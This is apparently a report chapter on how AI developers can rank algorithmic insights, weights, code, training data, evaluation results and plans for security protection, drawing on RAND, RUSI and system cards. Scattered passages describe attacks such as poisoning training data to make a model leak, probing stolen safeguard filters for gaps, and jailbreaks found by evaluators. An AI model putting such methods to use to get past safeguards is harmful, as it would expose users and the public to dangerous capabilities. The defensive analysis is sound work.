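An insight's uplift score comes from an estimate of lead time, but people who have thought hard about AI security still disagree about whether insights in general deserve as much protection as weights. The answer affects everyone at the company because protecting insights, unlike locking up a weights file, requires changing how researchers talk to each other.

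### The case for putting insights first

The best-known version of this argument is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024), which says companies needed top-level security for algorithmic secrets years before they needed it for weights. He argued that someone who stole GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would gain little, but that developers were already working on the methods for much more powerful systems, such as new uses of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He also expected developers to run short of training text, so a rival without the new methods would get stuck even if it had far more chips.

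Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument, concluding only that certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who stole that technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

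They also describe a danger that doesn't depend on rival companies. Many post-training and inference methods take little compute to apply, so a small team could use a stolen one to strengthen a model that anyone can download. Suppose a developer finds a fine-tuning method that makes open models much better at planning work with dangerous viruses. The method might fit on a page and still deserve a harm score of 5, because the thief wouldn't need a large cluster to use it.

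The contrast between one model and all later models no longer holds if the stolen model can do research. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights, because the thief could use the model to produce new insights. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about automated research suggests that such a model may be close. A developer that has one has little reason to rank its insights above its best internal model.

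Aschenbrenner's forecasts are hard to check. He expected American companies to be years ahead of China if they kept their secrets, but predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. By early 2026 the best open models, several of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Leaks could explain such a small gap, but so could publication, independent discovery and distillation.

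### The case for putting weights first

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and would focus on protecting the weights of the most capable models. An employee can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two, but copying a trillion parameters by hand at one a second would take about 32,000 years (Brundage's figure of hundreds of thousands of years is too high).

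Employees also take what they know with them when they change jobs, and other companies may find the same idea on their own. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's R1 model used an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier, and that he had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model. He adds that a secret is only valuable when someone runs it on computing hardware, which is easier to control than an idea.

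Secrecy also slows the company that practises it, because fewer people can look at each problem. Brundage thinks a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable for a company only a few months ahead of its competitors. Secrecy may also slow the whole field. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study, describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code, and reports some scholars' argument that it slows innovation because companies duplicate each other's projects.

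Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. He also pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though, several people told him, an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He argued that keeping a lead with security that slows research to 90% speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

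A developer can also make that comparison without assuming that security either works completely or fails completely. Security that slows progress by 10% loses the developer 1.2 months of progress a year. If rivals become six times as efficient each year, stealing an insight with a compute multiplier of 3 saves a thief 7.4 months, so the security is justified if it prevents one such theft about every six years. Security that slows progress by 50% would have to prevent one about every 15 months.

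This sum covers only the rival that would have stolen the insight. Competitors that don't steal anything benefit from the slowdown, which is why Aschenbrenner called the problem a tragedy of the commons and wanted every American company to accept the same restrictions.

Only some of these objections should affect an insight's tier. The scores for replacement and shelf life already cover publication and independent discovery. Staff turnover affects how easily an insight leaks, which matters for the controls but not the tier. Lost productivity is a reason to keep the top tier small. An insight should share a tier with frontier weights only if its own scores justify it, and probably few insights will qualify. Even Brundage thinks some algorithmic secrets are worth protecting for a time.

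### How RAND studied the theft of insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their insight security levels largely on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed separately. Participants judged which attackers could use each route to an insight and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum to look for mistakes and omissions.

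The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into scores from 1 to 5. A high score probably means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that each of them thought it was easy. The study's tables don't give the individual scores, so readers can't see how close the votes were.

The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders, three hardware specialists and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one person with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. It was therefore better placed to judge attacks than how much a restriction would slow research.

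The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are specific to insights. Three of the new routes involve watching or listening to people at work, and two involve what current or former employees might reveal. The sixth involves corrupting training data so that a model later leaks information. The study doesn't present the list as complete.

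Workshop participants consistently treated attempts to get information out of people as the highest priority. Many such leaks need no bribe or threat. A researcher at a conference may not know which technical details the company considers secret. A tier scheme can help if each insight's entry briefly states what staff may say about it in public.

Several routes looked feasible even for amateurs because they depend on mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A developer should fix these before paying for elaborate protection of its best ideas. The limited public record is consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions security breaches at leading AI companies that were not weight theft, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. Staff discuss insights by email, but nobody sends a frontier model's weights that way. In another case, Linwei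 Ding took documents from Google.

### What ISL1 to ISL5 add

Each insight security level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the matching level for weights (WSL1 to WSL5 in the 2026 study). RAND lists the minimum measures it would expect at each level, whereas Dean defined his levels for secrets by how much an attacker could get.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds for insights | Effect on daily work |
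|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests | Very small |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Encrypted devices; access by role; sensitive research only for teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Formal sensitivity labels; documented compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
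| ISL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated networks; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; separate encryption for each compartment; soundproofed rooms | Severe, and extends into private life |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Hardened, isolated buildings; cleared staff; no remote work; separate suppliers for different compartments | Secrecy takes priority over convenience and uptime |

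Daily work becomes harder at ISL3. In RAND's fictional company, a data researcher asks about a training recipe. At ISL2, she gets a summary from the recipe's owners through her manager. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe has to write the summary and send it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because no information has passed between the two compartments before. Staff also have to sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, keep their desks clear and accept spot checks.

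Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that companies in defence contracting and other regulated industries already maintain measures like these. They first expect a formal classification of information at ISL3, so a developer that sorts its insights into tiers has begun one part of ISL3, even if it is aiming for a lower level.

At ISL4, two people must approve the same request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient if it leaks. The company reviews what staff publish, makes them report certain relationships and restricts foreign travel. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier developer could presumably run its own model inside the isolated network, but the ban might be a heavy burden for smaller companies.

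At ISL5 the researcher can't contact the recipe's owners because she doesn't know who they are. Her request goes through administrative staff who aren't cleared to see technical content, and two people together hand over the answer on a storage device.

ISL4 and ISL5 may require help from the national security community, and some of their measures might be impossible without government involvement. Staff vetting is the clearest case. Thiergart considers the US security clearance process too slow for AI companies. Brundage thinks the companies can't require clearances for everyone because many of their most important staff aren't American citizens. The ISL5 benchmark would accept an equivalent check instead of a clearance.

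*AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments help by adapting staff vetting to AI work, sharing classified intelligence about threats and paying for protections that companies can't justify commercially. It doesn't independently support RAND's view, because three of the RAND study's authors also worked on the agenda. It also discloses that some of its other authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

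### The dispute over physical security

The experts broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the importance of compartments and staff security. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some participants with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states.

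Each group may be relying on the attacks it knows best. Companies usually learn about network intrusions, while an intelligence officer may know of eavesdropping operations that never became public. A developer can gather some evidence by inventing a harmless "insight", having one team discuss it as they would a real one, and hiring professional testers to discover it. If the testers succeed by listening from outside the building, the developer has a reason to pay for soundproofing, but their failure would be little evidence of what a state could do.

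The experts also disagree about whether strict security is worth the lost productivity, which depends partly on how much a particular company would lose. A developer could try ISL3 rules on one research team for a few months before imposing them on everyone. The trial would show roughly how many questions went unanswered and how long approvals took, which a panel made up mostly of security specialists couldn't tell the developer.

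### When weights and insights need different levels

In RAND's example of WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, the company would try to stop a state-backed group from stealing its weights, but would protect its insights only against opportunistic professionals. ISL2 isn't meant to stop a disgruntled employee.

Any difference between a model's tier and the tier for the insights behind it should come from their scores. A model that could help kill large numbers of people might score 5 for harm, while the insights score only 2 for lasting uplift because most of them are public. WSL4 for the model and ISL2 for the insights would then be a sensible combination. It would be much harder to defend if the company had chosen ISL2 only because its insights were difficult to protect.

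A large gap between the levels can also make the weights' protection less useful. The rival with 20,000 chips described earlier would need 289 days to train an equivalent model. If it stole a recipe with a compute multiplier of 3, it could do so in about 96 days without stealing the weights. A terrorist group without chips couldn't do this. WSL4 with ISL2 may therefore be good enough if the developer mainly fears such groups, but not if it fears a state with large data centres.

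Insights can also need a higher tier than a model's capability alone would justify. Any weights that reveal an insight must be protected at that insight's tier or higher, which limits how much money the developer can save on storing the model.

If a developer puts a new network architecture in its top tier and then uses it in a small model, that model's weights also need top-tier protection until the architecture becomes public or loses its value. Even if the model is harmless, a thief could infer much of the architecture from the sizes and arrangement of the numbers in the weights file. A rule for filtering training data would probably be harder to infer from the weights, so using one might not raise their tier.

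The developer can test whether a model's weights reveal an insight by giving them to skilled engineers who don't know the method and seeing what they recover in a few weeks. It should do this before releasing the model openly or installing it on a customer's own machines, since either could give the insight away. If the engineers fail, the insight may still be at risk, because a well-funded rival could spend much longer on the problem.

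The rule doesn't work in reverse. A dangerous model's weights may belong in the top tier even if textbooks describe most of the methods used to train it.

### Three kinds of source code

Source code is too varied for a single tier. Leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, according to IFP, an American think tank. Some of it contains a company's most valuable insights, some would help an attacker bypass the company's safeguards, and much of it is ordinary software.

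| Code | Test | Starting tier |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Replace a component with the best public equivalent and measure how much more computation or time training needs | Same as the most sensitive insight it contains |
| Serving and safeguard code | Let one test team read the code, give another only a customer's access, and compare how often they get past the safeguards | At most the tier of the model it protects, unless it contains a more sensitive insight |
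| Ordinary product code | Ask an outside engineer what a rival could learn from the code but not from using the product | A low tier, once it contains no passwords or keys |

A component of the training code has a compute multiplier of 1.2 if a trial run without it needs 1.2 times as much computation. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, the component would save a rival about five weeks. A program that draws graphs can go in a lower tier if replacing it changes nothing. The number of lines is a poor guide to a component's tier, because a 20-line settings file may contain the results of hundreds of experiments.

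Small trials will miss some valuable code. A method might help only in very large runs, or only in combination with another method. Software that keeps thousands of chips working together may make no difference on ten chips, yet Google's software for this was among the trade secrets Ding stole. The engineers who wrote a component should therefore be able to argue for a higher tier than its trial results would give it.

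Serving code runs a finished model for customers. It can contain insights too, such as ways to produce answers more cheaply, so the developer should also measure how much more each answer costs with a public alternative.

Secrecy should matter much less for the parts of serving code that control access. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the keys. If an attacker could get in just by reading the access-control code, the developer should fix the flaw instead of relying on a high tier to hide it.

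Safeguard filters can't yet meet that standard, because a thief could test a stolen filter in private for gaps that its makers don't know about. At most, this would let the thief use the model's dangerous abilities through the live service, so this risk never justifies putting the filter in a higher tier than the model. The filter can often go one tier lower, because a developer that discovers the theft can change the filter but can't recall stolen weights. A developer that would need months to replace its filter, or probably wouldn't notice the theft, should keep the filter in the model's tier.

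Product code includes menus and billing pages. Part of a website's code runs in the customer's browser, where anyone can read it, so the RAND benchmark for ISL2 forbids keys in code that runs on customers' devices. Tampering with product code is often a bigger danger than theft, since someone who secretly altered a sign-in page could collect customers' passwords.

### What a whole repository adds to a few lines

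Thiergart points out that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Those lines may be enough for a leading rival, which already has a training system to put them in. A less capable thief gains much more from the whole repository, which would let it use the insight without building its own training pipeline. A complete custom pipeline can require tens of thousands of lines, and the parts of the stolen copy would already work together.

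A repository also contains its earlier versions, which show the methods the team tried and abandoned. Comments may explain why one setting worked better than another. If an engineer deletes a sensitive method from the current version, it usually remains in older ones, so the repository shouldn't move to a lower tier because of the deletion alone.

Passwords and keys can stay in the history in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND's earlier study that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets of this kind. At that rate, a repository with 100,000 commits would have about 550 that contain secrets. A company that scans its code should have far fewer, but a single exposed password or key may be enough for an attacker.

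The whole repository could also help an attacker do damage. Thiergart warns that stolen algorithmic secrets allow better-informed sabotage. Unlike a few lines describing one method, the full code shows how the training system fits together and which small changes its checks might miss.

A repository should have its own inventory entry. It belongs in a higher tier than its most sensitive part if the whole would let a thief build something that no single part would. Even when the whole is no more sensitive than its parts, one valuable component can put thousands of harmless files in a high tier. Moving that component to a small, restricted repository, and letting other engineers run it without reading it, is often easier than protecting every file at that tier.

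AI coding assistants can undo this separation. An assistant with access to all of the company's code might suggest a restricted method to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the file containing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this. The assistant should be able to search only the files that its current user may read. That won't be enough if the developer has trained the assistant on restricted code, because the model may have memorised parts of the code and could repeat them to any user.

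## Place datasets, evaluation results and strategic plans

"Training data" covers an even wider mixture than source code. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of sources for its Claude 4 models: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. A thief would want each of these for a different reason, so they can't all go in one tier.

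### Sort training data by what makes it sensitive

A raw copy of the public web belongs in the lowest tier because anyone can collect the same pages. Once the developer has filtered the copy, it reveals what the filter kept, so it belongs in the same tier as the filter.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden loyalties and backdoors in AI models, adds a safety reason for keeping filters secret: poisoned pages that get through are harder to write for an attacker who doesn't know how the filter works. The paper concedes that secrecy reduces productivity and could leave the developer with worse filters. It also suggests planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has tampered with the filter. The list of samples needs at least the filter's tier, because a saboteur with the list could make the filter catch those samples and let others through.

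Personal data is sensitive because exposing it can harm the people it describes. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) mentions user conversations, health records and financial transactions among the data that developers may train on. A rival would learn little from one patient's record, but a thief could use it for blackmail. A large set of such records would probably score 3 for harm, or 4 if it could lead a violent person to someone in hiding. The records lose little sensitivity with age, since a diagnosis can stay sensitive for the patient's whole life.

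Licensed material is usually less sensitive. If a rival can buy the same licence, difficulty of replacement scores 2, and lasting uplift can't score higher than 2. The licence may still require particular controls, which the developer should record separately from the tier.

Expert examples and training tasks are more valuable to a rival. Suppose a developer pays specialists $100 an hour to write 20,000 hard problems with automatic graders, and each problem takes three hours. The set costs $6 million, but its tier depends on how long a rival would need to produce an equivalent. A rival with 200 specialists working 20 hours a week would finish the 60,000 hours of work in 15 weeks. Stealing the set would therefore save it at most three and a half months on those skills, and less if a supplier sells similar problems to everyone. The problems also lose their value once models can solve nearly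 all of them.

Suppliers often hold copies of this kind of data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how a contractor left a folder open to anyone, with guidance inside on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Nobody found evidence of malicious use, but the case shows why a tier's controls have to apply at the supplier too.

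The text a developer removes from its training data can be the most dangerous text it holds. Developers filter out material on weapons so that the model won't learn it, which leaves them with a collection of that material. Even if every page was public, a thief who stole the collection wouldn't have to search for the pages, and someone could use it to train an open model. A specialist should score the collection as a whole.

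Deleting the removed text is the simplest protection. If the developer wants to recognise the same pages later, it can keep a fingerprint of each one (a short code computed from its text). A thief with a copy of the web could compute the same codes and identify the removed pages, unless the developer uses a secret key in the calculation.

| Data | Starting tier | What would justify a lower one |
|---|---|---|
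| Raw public text | Lowest | Not applicable |
| Filtered public text | Same as the filter | Engineers fail to infer the filter from the text |
| Personal records | Set by harm to the people described | Removal of details that identify them, checked by trying to identify them again |
| Licensed material | Low, plus the licence's conditions | Publication by the owner |
| Expert examples and training tasks | Set by lasting uplift | Models solve nearly all the tasks, or suppliers sell equivalents |
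| Removed hazardous text | Set by a weapons specialist | Evidence that the collection adds nothing to public sources |
| Answers written by the developer's own model | Same as that model | A test model trained on them turns out much weaker |

A description of a dataset can go in a lower tier than the dataset itself. Charnock and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that information about training data helps outside evaluators infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned. Sharing it also increases security and intellectual property risks. At the most open level of access they describe, a company shares a detailed breakdown of its datasets, examples from its fine-tuning data and an account of how it selected them. A breakdown by subject might be enough to show an evaluator that the model was trained on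 a lot of virology.

### Five kinds of evaluation result

Test records range from scores that the developer advertises to instructions that nobody should publish.

| Result | What an attacker gets | What a rival gets | Starting tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | A hint about which model to misuse | A target to beat | Lowest after release; before that, the tier of the release plan |
| Held-out test questions | Sometimes hazardous facts | A chance to train on the answers | The higher of the questions' harm and lasting uplift |
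| Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | A more dangerous version of any model the method works on | Sometimes a way to improve ordinary performance | Set by the most harm the method adds to any model a thief could get |
| Records of successful misuse | Dangerous answers, without needing the model | Little | Set by the harm the answers could do |
| Unfixed weaknesses in safeguards | Blocked abilities of the live model | A warning to check its own safeguards | Same as the model |

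Held-out questions are test questions that the developer keeps out of training so that the test stays fair. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. If the results leaked onto the web, a later model could memorise them and score well without being any better at prediction. The academics will presumably publish in time, so the questions will lose their value even without a leak. Because there are only 21 results, each one that becomes public spoils almost 5% of the test.

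To find out the worst a model can do, testers develop methods for drawing out its dangerous abilities, including prompts, extra training and software that lets the model use tools. Many of these methods would also work on models that anyone can download, so scoring a method only by its effect on the developer's own model could badly understate the harm it could cause.

A record of successful misuse might contain a correct answer to a question about growing a pathogen. Testers can often delete the answer and keep the question, the grade and the expert's reasons for the grade. If they need the answer to settle a later dispute, one copy in the top tier should be enough.

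A weakness in a safeguard is most sensitive before the developer fixes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run the chats without those filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the disclosure, says the gap lasted eleven months and led Anthropic to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known types of weapon. If Anthropic had disclosed the gap while it was open, thousands of people would have learned where they could ask about bioweapons without being filtered. Disclosing it after the fix did little harm to security and corrected a rating that outsiders had relied on.

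The finding could therefore move to a low tier once Anthropic had closed the gap and checked for the same mistake elsewhere. Those steps would not justify moving the stored chats to a low tier, because some may contain answers the filters would have blocked.

### What recent system cards publish

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says in its executive summary that Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapon, but not with new ones. The summary also reports that, in one set of tests run without Anthropic's production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model. It discloses that Anthropic has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce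 false alarms.

An attacker could learn from the summary, for example, that the filters matter more than the model's own refusals. But it contains no test questions or working jailbreaks, so the attacker would still have to find a way past the filters.

Other cards follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names eight biology and chemistry tests, from general troubleshooting to predicting whether a coronavirus could enter cells. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, for GPT-6.2, OpenAI admitted that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and said it had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

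Aggregate figures can tell the public a lot about a dangerous test without revealing the participants' ideas. In one exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to card extracts in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

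Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to publish the result that would have made it conclude that the model had crossed the next threshold. Publishing that number would hardly help anyone build a weapon, though Anthropic may not have settled on one. He also disputed the company's decision on automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as three. Outsiders can only make such challenges if somebody publishes the figures.

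Anthropic's risk reports are more explicit about what they omit. Anthropic (2025) removed commercially sensitive text from its pilot report only where the public benefit would not have justified revealing it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted the entire appendix just before the published one on model weight security.

Someone other than the author should check such redactions. For the pilot report, METR and an internal review team saw all the redacted text and commented on whether removing it was appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, drew on five passages that the public could not read. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

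In August Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 whether its draft report omitted or over-redacted anything. The model had access to internal documents, messages and code, and took 24 minutes. Its review began by pointing out the conflict of interest, which is a good reason not to rely on such a check alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the report improved his opinion of Anthropic, but only if the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

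### Who has a claim to the results

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test them for dangerous abilities. Hurel and colleagues note that companies signing the EU's Code of Practice also promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to versions of a model without safeguards where appropriate. The code doesn't define how much access is sufficient.

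Legislators sometimes ask for much more than a system card contains. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents during its evaluations, US Rep. Casar's office asked what the 141,006 test runs in the company's review had covered, what the task prompts were, and what the model's reasoning traces showed. Anthropic could publish the number and type of runs. If the prompts and traces would show how to repeat an attack, officials could read them in confidence.

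The public has the strongest claim to see evaluation results that show people are taking risks they don't know about. This claim covers the fact that a safeguard failed, how long it was off and whether the developer's earlier assurances still hold, but it rarely extends to the exact prompt that got past the safeguard.

### When a result is an algorithmic insight

In a proposal for security standards, *AI Security Priorities* lists evaluation results, training methods and new architectures as examples of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a definition that covers techniques, methods and design know-how, and a test score is none of these. The papers share authors, so this is probably loose wording more than a real disagreement, but security teams following different papers could put the same evaluation results in different tiers.

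A developer can choose a tier for an evaluation result by asking what a rival would do differently after reading it. Suppose a team trains 40 small models on different mixtures of data and records their scores in a table. The table shows which mixture to use, so it reveals the insight and should be in the same tier as the insight. A rival who sees the finished model's score on a public exam learns only that the model is good. A record of failed experiments can also count as an insight by this test.

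### RUSI's matrix for sharing with evaluators

Outside evaluators need some high-tier material, so developers must decide what to show them and under which controls. Hurel and colleagues built a matrix for this decision by consulting 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted experts individually. Other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

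The matrix has a row for each of eight kinds of access and a column for each of eight risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. An earlier table in the study combines training and evaluation data, but the matrix lists them separately.

| Risk | Training data | Evaluation data and results |
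|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's capabilities | High | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Medium | Low |
| Getting past safeguards | Low | Medium |
| Using the model for real-world harm | Medium | Low |
| Accidental exposure | High | High |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium |

The study gives neither kind of data a rating for theft of the model or for access that continues after it should have ended. It considers permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Evaluation data and the ability to query the model carry the least overall risk.

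These ratings are useful for choosing controls but can't replace tiers. They measure how much access helps an attack, and are "merely indicative" according to the study. Many of the study's examples come from incidents that did not involve third-party evaluators, so there is little evidence yet of how often evaluators leak.

The rows are also too broad for a tier scheme. The training data row is rated high for rebuilding capabilities because it includes methods and data pipelines, but a copy of some licensed books would not reveal those. The evaluation row covers both ordinary scores and known vulnerabilities. Its explanation for tampering repeats the one for rebuilding capabilities word for word, apparently by mistake, so the "low" rating for tampering has no separate explanation.

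Because of the two "high" ratings for accidental exposure, a developer that shares top-tier results should let evaluators read them on its own systems instead of sending copies. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logins that expire automatically, a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins, and contracts that require the evaluator to destroy data. A small evaluator that cannot meet the top tier's requirements in its own office could still work in a room that the developer controls.

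Sharing less has drawbacks too. According to Charnock and colleagues, internal results help outsiders interpret their own findings and verify a company's safety claims. If the developer sends only a summary, the evaluator may have to take those claims on trust.

Evaluators also create sensitive material. An evaluator with only a customer's access might discover a universal jailbreak, which would belong in a higher tier than anything the developer had shared. The contract should therefore assign a tier to the evaluator's findings and transcripts before testing starts. Hurel and colleagues suggest that the contract also require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

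### Plans that expire and plans that don't

Most strategic plans can't hurt anyone outside the company, so their tier depends on how much lasting uplift they would give someone who obtained them. That uplift is often low because the plans soon go out of date. For example, a rival who learned a release date could launch first, but the date is useless once the developer announces it. The developer can record in the inventory entry when the protection ends.

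Information about a chip purchase can stay valuable to a competitor until the developer's next model comes out. Before the developer signs the contract, the competitor could try to buy the same chips. Afterwards, it could still use the order to estimate the likely size of the next model. If 100,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they can do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the competitor could plan its own training run around that figure.

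Safety reports sometimes reveal a developer's plans early. In August 2026, Anthropic's Risk Report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The disclosure gave rivals some information about Anthropic's progress and let the public know that a stronger model already existed. By using the placeholder name Model 2, the company could discuss the model's risks without announcing a product. A developer should decide in advance which facts about unreleased models its safety reports may include, so that commercial confidentiality doesn't delay a safety warning.

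The schedule in a research roadmap goes out of date within months, but the reasons for choosing one approach and abandoning another may be useful for years. It makes sense to split the document, giving the schedule a low tier with an end date and the technical reasons the same tier as the insights they describe.

Security plans can keep their value for even longer, because building layouts and alarm rules may stay the same for a decade. They are also the main exception to the rule that plans cause no harm outside the developer, since a thief could use one to reach the weights of a dangerous model. A security plan should therefore start in the same tier as the most sensitive asset it protects.

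When part of a security plan describes a temporary weakness, its tier should fall only after someone has checked that the weakness is fixed. Suppose a plan says that a server room will lack a second lock until March, but the builders don't finish until June. A label that expired in March would expose the gap for three months.

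## Check what low-tier items reveal in combination

A developer can score every item correctly and still expose a valuable secret through items in its lowest tiers. Items that are harmless individually can be sensitive as a set, which is called the aggregation effect or mosaic effect. One routine settings file may belong in a low tier, but a thief who collects enough such files might work out something the developer keeps in a high tier.

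### How American law treats collections

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship that met the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items did not already reveal. Those standards required an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

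Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, argues against classifying plain compilations of unclassified items, because an adversary can gather the items and make the same compilation. Quist relies on the "keystone principle", a US Department of Energy rule against dividing classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified. On this view, if harmless-looking pieces together reveal a secret, at least one of them has been misclassified and should be classified. Quist accepts that a compilation may need classifying when an expert has added something to it, such as a judgement about which figures are reliable.

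Classifying by quantity also leaves the boundary between tiers unclear. Quist mentions a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified. The rule doesn't cover a list of 23 silos, or 499. A developer would have the same problem if it put "large collections of experiment logs" in a higher tier without saying what a large collection could reveal.

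Courts have not treated compilations consistently. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 major combat units. A district court ordered the Army to release the ratings and pointed out that different people could have requested them one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the order, largely because it deferred to the Army's account of its own rules.

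In a 1978 case, a court let the National Security Council withhold an ordered, dated list of report titles, including the unclassified ones. The court left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order, so the sequence may have been more sensitive than the titles. Dates and run numbers in a developer's files can similarly reveal more than the records they connect.

The mosaic argument takes its name from court decisions such as *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which judges compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces. Agencies use the argument to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, considers the theory "essentially valid" but thinks agencies have applied it too broadly, and wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

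Trade-secret law can also protect a combination of well-known elements. The combination has to be unique and give its owner a competitive advantage, according to *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers*, a 1965 appeals court decision that Quist cites. A training recipe made entirely of published techniques could therefore qualify. Effort alone is generally not enough, so a company that spent months copying public methods into one file would have a weak claim. The same distinction applies to protection tiers. A survey of 200 published techniques can go in a low tier, while a note listing the seven the developer uses may belong with its insights.

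### Eight leaks out of twelve

Suppose a training recipe consists of twelve yes-or-no design choices, which gives 2^12, or 4,096, possible recipes. If a rival needs 10^22 operations to try each one, trying them all takes 4.1 × 10^25 operations. If eight of the choices leak, only 2^4, or 16, recipes remain, and trying them all takes 1.6 × 10^23 operations, 256 times fewer.

Leaks that look trivial one at a time can together be decisive for a rival with a limited budget. The table is based on a hypothetical rival that can run 100 trials and picks recipes at random from those that remain.

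| Choices leaked | Recipes left | Operations to try them all | Chance of success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 2,048 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 39% |
| 6 | 64 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 100% |
| 8 | 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 100% |

A single leak raises the rival's chance of success by about 2.4 percentage points, so someone scoring that choice alone could reasonably put it in a low tier, even though six leaks together guarantee success.

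The keystone principle is burdensome to apply here because no single choice matters more than the others. Each leaked choice halves the number of possible recipes, whichever choice it is. To keep the rival's chance below 10%, the developer could let only two choices leak, so it would have to protect ten of the twelve. It would be simpler to keep the whole recipe as one inventory entry with one tier.

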